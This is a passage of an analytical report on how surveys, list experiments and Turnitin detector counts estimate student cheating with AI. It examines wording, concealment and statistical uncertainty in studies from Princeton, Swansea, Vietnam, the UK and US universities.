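Princeton's student newspaper surveys each graduating class, and Etherton and Wingate (2025) introduced the fourth of these surveys in *Senior Survey 2025*. According to Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*, more than 500 seniors took part, and almost three in ten admitted cheating on an exam or assignment at least once while at Princeton. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* gives the figure as 29.9% and adds that most of this cheating involved AI.

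The 29.9% includes every kind of cheating, such as copying a friend's problem set or looking at a phone during an exam, so it doesn't measure AI-written work or even cheating with AI. It also covers a whole degree, and the class of 2025 spent more than a year at Princeton before ChatGPT existed. The share was higher before chatbots were available. The Daily Princetonian (2023) reports that 36% of the class of 2022, who graduated months before ChatGPT's release, admitted cheating, compared with 25.4% of the class of 2023.

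The newspaper also asked seniors whether they had used a language model for an assignment when it was not allowed. In 2025, 25% of those taking arts degrees and 37% of those taking engineering degrees said they had, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*. A year later, the shares were 27% and 46% (The Daily Princetonian, 2026). Over the same year, the share who admitted to cheating of any kind fell from 29.9% to 24.8%.

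These answers are hard to reconcile unless some students don't regard forbidden AI use as cheating. If engineers made up about 28% of respondents, as they did of the class of 2023, then about 32% of the 2026 respondents had used a language model against the rules. Even if all of the 24.8% who admitted cheating had done so with AI, another 7% of respondents had broken a ban on AI without admitting to cheating. The real share is probably larger, because some of the 24.8% must have cheated in other ways.

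Students may also not know what the rules are. At Michigan, 61% of respondents had taken a course that banned AI for all purposes, 25% had taken one with no policy on AI, and 20% had taken one whose policy was unclear. At Boston University, between 8% and 21% of Ghalili's respondents were unsure whether particular behaviours counted as misconduct. Delphino's only interviewee had reported using AI when it was not allowed, but said in the interview that "there was no policy", so counting the earlier answer as a violation could be a mistake.

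Surveys can avoid these problems by naming the behaviour instead of the offence, as HEPI and YouGov do. But students still have to decide what "AI-generated text" means. A student might write a rough paragraph, ask ChatGPT to improve it and paste the new version into an essay. The chatbot produced the final wording, but the student supplied the argument and many of the phrases. One student in this position might tick "included AI-generated text directly", while another might consider it a grammar check and tick nothing. International students who write in their own language and use AI to translate it face the same choice.

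HEPI's results suggest that students' understanding of "generated text" may be changing. The share who had used AI for "generating text" for any purpose during the academic year fell from 64% to 56% between the last two waves, while the share who had ever put such text directly into assessed work rose by half. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that students may have moved to more specialised tools. Alternatively, some students may no longer think of a paragraph rewritten by a chatbot as generated text, in which case the later waves would omit work that the earlier ones counted.

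## Asking students what they would do

Researchers can ask students what they would do in a hypothetical situation, so that students don't have to confess to anything. Students who haven't yet had the chance to use AI for an assignment, as most hadn't in early 2023, can answer too. Researchers can also vary the situation, for example by making the punishment harsher, and see how the answers change.

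The answers estimate willingness under the stated conditions. To get from there to conduct, a researcher would need to know how many of the willing students go through with it and how many of the others do it anyway:

share who do it = (share willing × share of the willing who act) + (share unwilling × share of the unwilling who act)

The share of students who say they would hand in an AI-generated essay can be higher or lower than the share who actually do. Suppose 30 of 100 students say they would. If 10 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70 hand one in, the true figure is 17%. If 20 of the 30 and 14 of the other 70 do, it is 34%.

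The researchers in Vietnam asked students what they intended to do, in addition to running their list experiment. Psychologists at Swansea University in Wales focused their study on what students were willing to do.

### The Swansea survey

*Hey ChatGPT, give me a title for a paper about degree apathy* (Playfoot, Quigley and Thomas, 2024) reports an online survey of 160 psychology undergraduates in early March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. About 17% had never heard of ChatGPT or other AI writing tools, and the questionnaire included a short description of them. Asked whether they would ever use such tools to help write a university assignment, 31.9% of the students said yes. Asked an almost identical question about whether they had ever done so, 15% said yes.

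These percentages represent 51 and 24 students, so at least 27 were willing to use the tools but did not report having done so. Because the sample is small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 25% to 39% for students willing to use the tools and 9% to 21% for those who said they had.

Playfoot and colleagues then looked for traits that predicted willingness. They measured four personality traits and students' confidence in their study skills, and looked up grades in university records with the students' consent. They also measured *degree apathy*, a lack of interest in one's course, using eight statements they wrote, such as "I started my degree because I wasn't sure what else to do".

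Degree apathy was the main predictor of willingness. A student one standard deviation more apathetic than an otherwise similar student had about 2.2 times the odds of being willing. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so this would raise a one-in-three chance to about 52%. The paper describes such a student as 117% "more likely" to say yes, which could be misread as the chance itself more than doubling. Personality and grades made no significant difference. Even with all these measures, the statistical model correctly identified only 25 of the 54 students who had said yes or preferred not to say.

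### Risk and punishment

In the second part of the survey, students rated how likely they would be to use AI to help write an assignment, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They gave a rating for each of seven possible punishments, from nothing to expulsion, and then for each of seven chances of getting caught, from 0% to 99%.

With no risk or no punishment, students' average willingness was between "slightly" and "moderately". It dropped steeply as the risk of getting caught rose from zero. According to the paper's results section, each increase in risk up to 75% made students less willing and higher risks had no further effect, but the discussion section says willingness levelled off at 50%. Willingness followed a similar curve as punishments became harsher. It fell when students imagined having to redo the assignment, and again when the new mark was capped at a pass. Of the harsher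 punishments, only expulsion deterred students significantly more than the capped mark. Apathetic students were more willing than others when the risk was low, but the difference faded as the risk rose.

Playfoot and colleagues conclude that universities may not need infallible detection or very harsh penalties. The result suggests that students would use AI less if they expected to get caught, but the shape of the curve is less certain. A student who has answered "not at all" can't go lower, so some levelling-off was inevitable. Each student also rated all seven risks in a row, which made the purpose fairly obvious and may have prompted a lower number at each step. Giving each student only one risk, chosen at random, would have been a better test.

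The ratings would also be hard to turn into a forecast, because outside a questionnaire nobody tells students their chance of being caught. In YouGov's 2025 poll, as Times Higher Education reported, a quarter of UK undergraduates believed that AI-assisted work would go undetected. These students would act as if their risk were near the 0% end of the Swansea scale, however good their university's detector was. Because the Swansea students rated risks and punishments separately, their answers also don't show what they would do if they faced, say, a 25% chance of failing a module.

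### What could bias the 32%

Playfoot and colleagues define misuse as having AI generate most of the content of at least one section of an assignment, but they asked students about using AI "to help you write". A student who would only ask ChatGPT to correct grammar or suggest a structure could truthfully say yes. The 32% therefore overstates how many students were willing to misuse AI. It overstates even more how many were willing to submit largely AI-written work, since a single generated section may be a small part of an essay.

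In the BestColleges survey of American students from the same month, 47% of those who had used AI on coursework had let it do most or all of an assignment. If the same were true of the Swansea students, roughly 15% would have been willing to submit largely AI-written work and 7% would have done so already.

Playfoot and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think most students understood the question to be about cheating. They point out that people then discussed ChatGPT mainly as a cheating tool, and that students became less willing to use it as the risk rose. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker evidence because the risk questions mentioned getting caught. Even a student who saw nothing wrong with grammar help would hesitate to use it if a questionnaire mentioned expulsion.

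Having to give a student number probably pushed the figures down. Students entered their number before answering any questions about AI, and although the researchers stressed anonymity, a cautious student had good reason to say no. This would have affected the 15% more than the 32%, because only the 15% depended on students admitting to something they had already done. Part of the gap between the two figures may therefore come from reluctance to confess.

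The 27 students who had never heard of the tools probably lowered the 32% too, as some may have said no because they didn't know what they would use them for. If none of the 27 said yes, the share among students who knew of the tools was 38%.

It is harder to say how the choice of respondents affected the result. They were volunteers from one subject at one university. Their grades were close to the average for their year, and their conscientiousness and agreeableness scores were close to national averages. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that they were as willing to cheat as other students.

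### Plans in five countries

*Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher figure from a larger survey. On 19 and 20 January 2023, the researchers used SurveyMonkey to ask at least 200 students in each of Brazil, India, Japan, the UK and the US whether they would use ChatGPT "to assist with your studies" in the next term. On average, 74% said yes. The share was 94% in both Brazil and India, even though the Indian students tended to think that using ChatGPT for homework was unethical and that schools should prohibit it. The Brazilian students tended to disagree.

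This question was even broader than the one at Swansea, since having a concept explained counts as assistance with studies. In their discussion, Ibrahim and colleagues describe the 94% as students who would use ChatGPT for "homework and assignments", which is narrower than the question they asked. Their respondents also included school pupils, although the results for university students alone were broadly similar.

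The researchers asked a narrower question of 151 students at their own university, New York University Abu Dhabi. Of these students, 57% planned to use ChatGPT to help with assignments, while 69% of the 60 professors who responded planned to treat its use as plagiarism. The students surveyed made up only 7% of the student body, and those interested in ChatGPT may have been more likely to take part.

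In these surveys, fewer students said yes as the question became more specific: 74% would use ChatGPT for their studies, 57% for assignments and 32% to help write an assignment. The share was only 13.3% in the Middlebury survey, where the question specified a ban. Wording probably explains a large part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the students came from different countries and answered at different times.

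### If the university says no

Stephen Gow, Sam Illingworth and two colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland, in a project led from Edinburgh Napier University. Times Higher Education reported in July 2026 that 67% of the students who used AI for their degree said they would obey an instruction not to use it for all or part of an assessment. The researchers concluded that most of these students are honest most of the time.

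The other 33% of AI users make up only about 22% of everyone surveyed, because 32% of respondents did not use AI for their studies. Their answers also do not show that they cheat. Help with part of an assessment can be as little as a grammar check, and some of these students may never have had an assignment on which AI was forbidden, in which case they were guessing what they would do in future.

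The 33% also includes students with very different habits. If the 5.2% who usually or always ignore a ban are a share of the same group of users, about 28% fall between them and the 67%, and many of these may break a ban only occasionally.

Even the share of frequent rule-breakers is uncertain. In a preview of the same survey in April 2026, Gow and Illingworth wrote that more than 10% of students used AI for all or most assessments even if told not to, and that a further 20% sometimes did. Counting only AI users instead of all students can't explain the fall from 10% to 5.2%, because it should have raised the percentage. The researchers may have grouped the answers differently or removed some responses, since the total fell from over 7,000 to over 6,000. They also described the 10% as in line with estimates that 10–15% of students engage in *contract cheating*, which means getting someone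 else to do the work. But the 10% can include students who broke a ban on AI without using it to write any of their work.

Gow and Illingworth adapted their questionnaire from an Australian one. *Student use of Generative AI* (Chung, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) describes the Australian survey as anonymous and online, with 8,340 responses so far from four universities in the second half of 2024. The Australian newsletter Future Campus reported the results under the headline *40% cheat, 91% worried about being caught for AI use*, but the article doesn't give the question behind the 40%. If the figure covers everyone who had ever used AI against the rules, it may be close in meaning to the British 33%, which Times Higher Education reported under a much milder headline about the honest majority. In a 2026 paper on the Australian data, Chung and colleagues also write that most students avoid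 prohibited use, while a "significant minority" report breaking the rules.

The 67% could be too high. Students can easily promise to follow an instruction and then ignore it, and some who mean to follow it will break rules they don't know about. *Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 151 undergraduates in computing-related programmes in Hannover, Germany, and found that over half were unsure whether their AI use complied with their university's regulations.

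### Intention and conduct

To measure how much students' actions differ from their intentions, researchers would have to ask students what they intend to do and later find out what the same students did. Students in the Swansea survey answered both questions at once, so the difference between the 32% who were willing to use AI and the 15% who had used it doesn't show that half of the willing students chose not to. Some may not have had a suitable assignment in the three months since ChatGPT's release. The totals also don't show that the users came from the willing group. The 15% could be made up of 47% of the willing students and none of the others, or 30% of the willing and 8% of the others.

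Playfoot and colleagues found weak evidence that the two groups differ. Degree apathy predicted willingness but not past use. The only significant predictor of past use was low confidence in one's study skills. Perhaps bored students are more likely to say they would use AI, while struggling students are more likely to use it. However, only 27 students reported past use or preferred not to say, and the model correctly identified only four of them. With so few cases, the difference in predictors could easily be due to chance.

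Students' moral views are also an unreliable guide to their conduct. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 93% of students called it unacceptable to create assessed work with AI, and 82% objected even to creating parts of it. Wonkhe, a British higher education website, took this as a sign that students are not motivated to use AI to pass their degrees. But 9% of the same students had submitted work generated entirely by AI, many of them despite disapproving of it.

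One reason for such gaps is that students are under more pressure when they make these decisions than when they answer a questionnaire. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a review of recent research, argues that they weigh moral concerns against factors such as pressure, their own competence and how normal the behaviour seems. All of these can change between a survey and a deadline. Older research also found that cheating depends on the type of assessment. Playfoot and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 68% of students cheated on exams but only 44% on reports, a difference that researchers would miss if they asked a single question about willingness.

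Playfoot and colleagues also cite Williams, Nathanson and Paulhus (2010) in defence of self-reports. One of its two studies asked students about their cheating, and the other used Turnitin to measure how much of their assignments overlapped with existing sources. Similar traits predicted cheating in both, but the measured rate was lower than the reported one, so Playfoot and colleagues conclude that students had over-reported. The measured rate would also be lower if Turnitin missed some of the cheating, since an essay written to order need not overlap with any existing source. In any case, this research compares reports of past cheating with measured cheating, so it doesn't show how often students act on their intentions.

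Later surveys give a rough check on the Swansea answers. In March 2023, two thirds of the students there said they would not use AI to help write an assignment. By that November, HEPI found that 53% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work in some way, and a year later 88% had. HEPI asked a broader question of different students, but Swansea's 32% was almost certainly too low as a forecast of how many would accept some help from AI. It looks too high as a forecast of largely AI-written work, at least going by what students admit, since YouGov's figures for that in 2025 were between 9% and 15%.

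## List experiments: estimating cheating without asking for a confession

In YouGov's 2025 poll, between 9% and 15% of UK undergraduates admitted to submitting largely AI-written work, but others may have done the same and denied it. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, give two reasons for such underreporting, a form of social desirability bias. Students may fear penalties, which range from a failed assignment to expulsion, and they may want to protect their self-esteem and their reputation as honest, capable students. Anonymity removes the fear of penalties only if students believe the survey is anonymous, and some people dislike admitting to cheating even when nobody can trace the answer.

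In the University of Michigan survey, 80% of respondents thought their peers never, rarely or only sometimes followed AI policies, a far worse record than they claimed for themselves. Some may have hidden their own violations, in which case the bias in self-reports could be large. The university considers it equally possible that students misjudge their peers, just as they overestimate how much other students drink.

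### How a list hides the answer

A list experiment compares the counts of two randomly chosen groups. The control group's list has only harmless statements, such as "winter is my favourite season", and the treatment group's list adds one about cheating. The harmless statements should be true about equally often in both groups, so any difference between the average counts should come from the added statement:

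estimated share who cheated = average count in the treatment group − average count in the control group

The standard error depends on how much the counts vary within each group (the standard deviation, s) and on the number of students (n):

standard error = √(s²/n for the treatment group + s²/n for the control group)

In the invented class, 12 of 100 students had handed in largely AI-written work. This class can serve as the treatment group, with 100 very similar students as the control group. If an average of 1.80 harmless statements are true of each student, the control group's counts add up to 180. The treatment group's add up to 192, because 12 students have one more true statement to count. The averages are 1.80 and 1.92, and the difference of 0.12 gives an estimate that 12% of the class handed in largely AI-written work.

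Real groups are never this well matched. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, which is typical of short lists, the standard error with 100 students in each group is √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The estimate could easily come out at 30% or at an impossible −10%. Asking 100 students directly would give a standard error of only about 3 points if they all told the truth. The list's error is larger because the harmless statements that protect the students also add a lot of random variation to the counts.

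The method assumes that lists are assigned at random, that students count honestly, including the statement about cheating, and that adding this statement doesn't change how they answer the others. Researchers call such a change a *design effect*. For example, a student who finds the added statement insulting might answer 0 to the whole list.

Students who have cheated have the most reason to lie when the honest count would be very high or very low. If all the harmless statements are also true of such a student, the honest count is the maximum, which reveals the cheating, so the student may report one fewer (a *ceiling effect*). If the harmless statements are rarely true of anyone, even a count of 1 looks suspicious, so a student who has cheated may answer 0 (a *floor effect*). Researchers therefore try to include one harmless statement that is true of most students and another that is false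 for most.

*Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance rather than harmless statements to protect students. In one version, each student secretly rolls a die, says yes on a 1, says no on a 6, and otherwise answers truthfully. If 25% say yes, about 16.7% did so because of the die. The remaining 8.3% come from the two thirds who answered truthfully, so the estimated share who cheated is 8.3/66.7, or 12.5%. The instruction is strange, though, and a student who hasn't cheated may be unwilling to say yes just because of a die.

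### Vietnam, May 2023

Nguyen and Goto invited all nine schools of Thai Nguyen University to take part, and four agreed: engineering, information technology, medicine and pharmacy, and education. The schools sent the online survey to all their undergraduates, almost 20,000 people, and accepted responses up to a quota for each school. From 9 to 12 May 2023, 1,386 students gave valid responses. Students had good reason to be careful about admitting to cheating, because first offenders at the university fail the course, repeat offenders face expulsion, and the schools remind students of this every semester.

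The control group's four statements were about having served on the class management board, having received a top mark in any subject, planning to take summer courses and planning to do a master's degree. One treatment group also read a fifth statement, "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT". The table shows how many students in these two groups gave each answer.

| Number of true statements | Control group | Treatment group |
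|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 35 |
| 1 | 134 | 103 |
| 2 | 182 | 177 |
| 3 | 82 | 114 |
| 4 | 22 | 28 |
| 5 | – | 10 |
| Students | 457 | 467 |
| Sum of all counts | 832 | 961 |
| Average count | 1.821 | 2.058 |

The averages differ by 0.237, so an estimated 23.7% of students had cheated with ChatGPT. The standard deviations are 0.98 and 1.09, which gives a standard error of √(0.98²/457 + 1.09²/467) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%.

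After giving their counts, students in the control group also answered a direct question about whether they had used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests. Of the 457 students, 44 (9.6%) said yes. Nguyen and Goto conclude that students conceal this kind of cheating and that its true prevalence is "almost threefold" what they admit. The ratio is closer to two and a half. The gap between the list estimate and the direct answers is 14 points with a standard error of 7, so its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 28 points.

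The gap also shrinks when Nguyen and Goto adjust for differences between the groups in age, gender, year of study, school and similar characteristics. The list estimate then falls to 20.4%, about 11 points above the direct figure. That gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance alone could plausibly explain it. Random assignment makes such adjustments unnecessary in principle, and an 11-point gap would matter if it were real. But the conclusion that students hide their cheating is weaker if it depends on whether the researchers adjust for these differences.

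A second treatment group read a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. The list experiment estimated that 21.6% of students had this intention, and 22.5% of the control group admitted it when asked directly. Students may have been more open about their plans because nobody can punish them for something they haven't done yet. But the standard error was about 7 points, so the comparison could have missed a fair amount of concealment. The second treatment group also had more students with part-time jobs than the control group (30.5% against 22.5%), a difference that chance would rarely produce.

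Nguyen and Goto tested for design effects. An added statement can only raise a student's honest count, so the treatment group should have a smaller share of students at or below any given count than the control group. It did, with 29.6% of the treatment group answering 0 or 1, compared with 37.4% of the control group. Ceiling effects were probably minor too, because only 22 students in the control group, about 5%, said all four harmless statements were true.

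Careless answers are harder to rule out. Students who pick a number at random will average 2 on the control group's scale of 0 to 4, but 2.5 on the treatment group's scale of 0 to 5. This difference affects the estimate as if half of the careless students had cheated. If one in ten students in each group picked at random and 21% of the others had cheated, the estimate would be 24%.

The estimates for smaller groups are even less precise. Nguyen and Goto estimate that 35.1% of men and roughly 10% of women cheated, but their estimate for women in their first two years is −10%. They treat this as a lack of evidence that these women cheated, and report that cheating is 43 percentage points more common among women in later years. That gap includes 10 points from the negative estimate, even though the real share of women who cheated can't be below zero.

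### The UK, August 2024

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a similar design with undergraduates from across the UK. He recruited them through Prolific, an online research panel, and offered £9 an hour. Participants had to be in their second year or later, so that more of them would have done work that counted towards their degree. Prolific keeps participants anonymous, which should make it easier to answer a direct question honestly.

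The 616 students in the control group counted how many of six harmless statements were true. The 640 in the treatment group had a seventh on their list, that they had "used AI tools to cheat" on a university assessment in the last 12 months. The list experiment put the share who had cheated at 21.9%, with a standard error of 6.48 points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 9% to 35%. When 733 students from the control group and a pilot were asked directly, 8.87% said they had cheated this way, with a standard error of 1.05 points.

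Newton gave students in the treatment group a single option, "0 or 7", instead of separate options for 0 and 7. A student who chose 7 would have admitted cheating, while one who chose 0 would have denied it and made the others look more suspicious. In the control group, 34 students had answered 0 and only one had answered 6, so very few students in the treatment group could have had seven true statements. Newton therefore counted every "0 or 7" as 0.

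Each real 7 that he counted as 0 lowers the estimate by 7/640, or about 1.1 points, but there was probably at most one. A greater risk is that the combined option attracted students who didn't want to answer. If 1% of the treatment group chose it when their true count was 3, the estimate would be 3 points too low. The combined option also happens to solve the problem of random answers. With 7 counted as 0, a student who picks at random averages 3 in either group, so random answers no longer inflate the estimate.

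The pilot showed that people can misunderstand the format even when paying attention. One question listed five absurd statements and one true one, "I am a living human being", in fifth place. The right answer was 1, but many participants chose 5, apparently because they gave the true statement's position in the list instead of counting the true statements. Newton added an example to the instructions and left the pilot answers out of the list experiment.

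The gap between the list estimate and the direct answers is 13 points, or about two standard errors, almost the same as in Vietnam. Newton takes it as a sign that even Prolific's anonymity does not reassure students enough. But his direct question had a third option, chosen by 9.4%, for students who had used AI tools but didn't know whether it was cheating. Students in the treatment group had no such option and had to either count the statement or leave it out. If all the unsure students had counted it, the comparable direct figure would be 18.3%, and the remaining gap of under 4 points could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent concealment may therefore have been uncertainty about the rules, even though 85.3% of students said they knew what their university allowed.

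The sample was older than the UK student population. Only 23.5% of participants were 20 or younger, compared with 51.5% of UK students, and a quarter were at least 30. When Newton weighted the direct answers by age, the estimate rose only from 8.87% to 9.2%. He had tried to recruit more young students, but Prolific ran out of them after about 100.

Newton's estimate that between about 100,000 and almost 650,000 UK students cheat with AI also illustrates the denominator problem, because the two figures cover different populations. The lower figure applies the 8.87% from direct questioning to the 1.1 million undergraduates beyond their first year, the group he sampled. The higher figure applies the list estimate to all 2.94 million students in the UK, including first-years and postgraduates. The list estimate would give about 240,000 if applied to the same 1.1 million undergraduates.

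### How many students a precise estimate needs

A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of students, so reducing Newton's from 6.48 points to 1 point would take 6.48² ≈ 42 times as many students. His groups averaged 628 students, so each would need about 26,000, or about 53,000 in total. The 95% interval would still extend about two points either side of the estimate. With Newton's direct question, around 800 students would be enough to reach the same standard error.

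Researchers have to choose between a direct survey, which is precise but may give too low an estimate because students conceal cheating, and a list experiment, which is more private but has a very wide margin of error. Including more students in a direct survey doesn't correct for concealment. A list experiment with a few hundred students is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 30%. Comparisons between subjects, sexes or years of study need even more students, because the estimate for each smaller group has its own large error.

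Researchers can reduce the variation in the counts by pairing harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person, so that most students have exactly one of them. But if the counts hardly vary at all, students may realise that a higher number would reveal their cheating.

### What students mean by "cheat"

Both of these list experiments used the word "cheat" and let students decide what it meant. Newton asked control students who had used AI to cheat to describe briefly what they had done. About 178 gave a usable answer, including 61 of the 65 who had admitted cheating, 50 who were unsure and 67 who had said no.

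Only 29 of these comments described AI writing the main content of an assignment. One student reported giving ChatGPT a document and asking it "to write my essay". More students (44) had used AI for planning or ideas, and 26 had used it to explain or summarise material. Others had used it to proofread or rewrite their text, or to help with code. Some of the students who had asked AI for explanations still called this cheating.

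The 29 students are 4% of the 733 who answered the direct question, less than half of the 8.87% who said they had cheated. This is a rough minimum for largely AI-written work, because students could skip the comment. Newton also sorted each comment by its main theme. One student whose comment he placed under planning had AI turn research notes into first drafts of essays, then edited the drafts. If most of the AI's wording remained, those essays were also largely AI-written.

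The comments also allow a rough estimate of how many of the 21.9% handed in largely AI-written work. Even if all 29 students were among the 61 who admitted cheating and left a comment, they would be just under half of that group. If the same proportion held for the whole 21.9%, about 10% of students would have handed in largely AI-written work. That could be too low if students who hide their cheating tend to have done something more serious, or too high because some of the 29 may not have admitted cheating. The word "cheat" also excludes students who submitted generated essays with their lecturer's permission.

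### The American study in *Science*

In May 2026, Igor Chirikov, Ivan Smirnov and René Kizilcec published results in *Science* from a spring 2024 survey of 95,513 undergraduates at 20 US research universities. Chirikov told Kapoor that they had used an indirect method to make it easier for students to answer honestly. They found that 9% of students had used AI to cheat. The share was 26% among daily AI users and 7% among monthly users.

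News reports differ on whether the 9% is a share of all students or only of those who used AI. The Star's *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university* (2026) describes it as one in ten students. Kapoor, writing for Chirikov's university, gives it as "at least 9% of students who used AI". About two thirds of respondents used AI, so on her reading the figure is about 6% of all students.

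The other percentages support Kapoor's version. The University of California's *AI Use at UC* (2024) reports that 65% of its undergraduates used AI tools that year. Only 4% used them daily, 50% used them several times a month or a year, and the other 11% were in between. If 9 of every 100 students at similar universities had cheated, about one of the nine would be a daily user (26% of 4) and three or four would be occasional users (7% of 50). The remaining four or five would have to come from the 11 students in between, a rate of about 40%, which is far above the rate among daily users. If the 9% refers to the 65 users instead, the rate among these 11 is about 12%, which is between 7% and 26%. The 20 universities may have had a somewhat different mix of users, but it would have to be very different to be consistent with The Star's version.

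Chance is a much smaller problem with this many respondents. A list experiment with 95,513 students in two equal groups, and counts that vary as much as Newton's, would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But fewer students may have answered the cheating question. The University of Pittsburgh's *Artificial Intelligence Preliminary Report* (2025), which covers the same consortium's survey at Pittsburgh, notes that response numbers vary because students skip some questions and universities assign some sets of questions to only part of the sample.

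In Times Higher Education, Chan and Brownell criticised the wording about submitting AI-generated content as one's own. That wording was more specific than the wording used in Vietnam and the UK. It comes closer to describing largely AI-written work than "cheat" does, although one generated paragraph or a piece of code would also count. Chirikov calls the figures conservative because students don't always know the rules.

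The figures are also old. Chan and Brownell note that chatbots have since learned to work with images and audio and become much better at reasoning, and they call the results "historical data". Chirikov himself told Kapoor that the survey felt like it was "from a past life already".

The difference between daily and monthly users matters more as AI use grows. At the University of California, the 26% of daily users who cheated in 2024 would have been only about 1% of all students. Times Higher Education reported that by 2026, 32% of non-native English speakers in the Edinburgh Napier survey were using AI daily. If 30% of all students became daily users and 26% of them still cheated, the cheaters among them would make up about 8% of all students. That probably overstates the increase. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use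 AI more often. If the early daily users were unusually willing to cheat, later ones may bring the rate down.

### Do students cheat three times as much as they admit?

The Cheat Sheet's *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit* generalized the Vietnamese result. The newsletter rightly noted that the study covered only explicit cheating with ChatGPT, so it may have missed other forbidden AI use. If the generalization held, anyone could correct a direct survey by multiplying its result by about three.

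The UK study makes it more likely that some students hide their cheating when asked directly. In both studies, the list estimate was about 2.5 times the direct figure. If both measured the same underlying gap, combining them puts it at about 13.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.8. Chance would rarely produce a gap of nearly three standard errors. The ratio remains uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.6 when the studies are combined in the same way. That interval doesn't allow for careless answers in Vietnam or for the unsure students in the UK.

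A multiplier of 2.5, taken from surveys in which about 9% of students confessed, can't work for every survey. When more students confess, a smaller share is left who could be hiding something. Among Princeton's engineering seniors of 2026, 46% admitted using a language model when it was not allowed, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives 115%.

How much students hide also depends on the question. The Vietnamese students apparently hid past cheating but not their plans to cheat. Answering yes to "Did you cheat?" means admitting guilt, while HEPI and YouGov asked about particular uses of AI without calling them cheating. Students may find those uses easier to admit, and many of YouGov's respondents did admit to uses they considered unacceptable. Neither HEPI nor YouGov ran a list experiment on the same students, so nobody knows how much those students still hid.

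Indirect methods do not always produce high figures. The *Science* study's estimate of 6% of all students is below the 8.87% who told Newton directly that they had cheated. The two studies asked different students different questions, and the American wording leaves out many of the minor uses that Newton's students called cheating. This difference could easily outweigh the effect of a more private method.

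Even if students hid as much from YouGov as they did in Vietnam and the UK, it isn't clear how to correct YouGov's figures. Multiplying the 9% who had submitted wholly generated pieces by 2.5 gives about 22%, and so does adding 13.5 points. But for the 3% who had submitted one unedited, multiplying gives about 7% and adding about 16%. The two list experiments can't show which method is right, because nearly the same share of students confessed in both.

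## Counting papers flagged by detectors

Survey answers can't be corrected reliably without knowing how much students hide. AI-text detectors avoid this problem because they analyze the work itself. Their results are reported as a *flag rate*, the share of scanned papers that score above a set threshold, such as 80% AI-written. The best-known flag rates come from Turnitin, which has also described how its software produces them.

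### From an essay to a percentage

Turnitin (2024) describes its method in a white paper. The software moves a window of about five to ten sentences through the essay, one sentence at a time, and gives each window a score between 0 (very unlikely to be AI text) and 1 (very plausibly AI text). Most sentences fall into several windows, and a sentence's score is a weighted average of those windows' scores. The software labels sentences that score above a fixed cut-off as AI-written. The essay's percentage is the share of its sentences with that label, leaving out headings, lists, references, tables and code.

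Suppose an essay has 40 sentences of prose and a page of references. If 34 of the 40 sentences score above the cut-off, the essay gets 85% and is counted among papers with at least 80% AI text. If only 30 do, it gets 75% and is counted only among those with at least 20%, even though a language model may have written three quarters of it.

The 80% count therefore misses some largely AI-written papers, while the 20% count includes many that students mostly wrote themselves. If the detector made no mistakes, the share of largely AI-written papers would lie between the two.

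The software processes English papers only if they have at least 300 words of prose. Turnitin warns in its user guide that results for papers of a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing", because the software has only one window to judge. A short reflection that is half the student's own work may be scored as entirely AI-written, so courses with many short assignments could raise the 80% count. Lecturers see only an asterisk for scores from 1% to 19%, a range in which the software more often mistakes human writing for AI text.

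Turnitin changed the model again in October 2026 to better locate where human and AI text meet. The counts below all come from earlier versions.

### The counts from 2023 to 2026

Turnitin (2023) published a flag rate of 3.3% in July 2023, and Turnitin (2026) published a much higher one in February 2026. The table shows both rates and two running totals from between those dates.

| Period | Papers scanned | At least 80% AI text | At least 20% AI text |
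|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | 65 million | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | Over 200 million | About 3% | About 11% |
| April 2023 to about June 2024 | Over 250 million | About 3.4% | – |
| October 2025 to February 2026, English only | – | 14.8% | – |

Turnitin's April 2024 release, *Anniversary and number of papers reviewed sheds new light on data*, reported that out of 200 million papers, over 22 million had at least 20% AI text and over 6 million had at least 80%. A later Turnitin blog post reported that 8.4 million out of 250 million papers had at least 80%.

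Running totals are slow to show a change. Subtracting the first 65 million papers from the 200 million leaves about 135 million from July 2023 to March 2024. Around 4 million of these, or 3%, had at least 80% AI text, so the rate had barely changed. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, called this "a steady state" in an interview for Prothero's *New Data Reveal How Many Students Are Using AI to Cheat* (2024). The same subtraction for the next 50 million papers gives a rate anywhere from 3% to 5%, because Turnitin rounded its totals. The series then has a gap of more than a year, so it is impossible to tell from it whether the rate rose to 14.8% gradually or suddenly.

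The counts for the 200 million papers come to 11% with at least 20% AI text and 3% with at least 80%. *More than Half of Students Continue to Use AI to Write Papers* (Lucariello, 2024) gives these counts in its second sentence, but they don't support the claim in its title and opening sentence.

The closest figure to "half" in Turnitin's release comes from a survey by Tyton Partners, a consultancy, in which nearly half of students used generative AI for any purpose at least once a month. Turnitin itself counted papers, not students. Prothero correctly reported the 3% as three in every hundred assignments, but the word "cheat" in the title is accurate only if those students broke a rule.

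### From 3.3% to 14.8%

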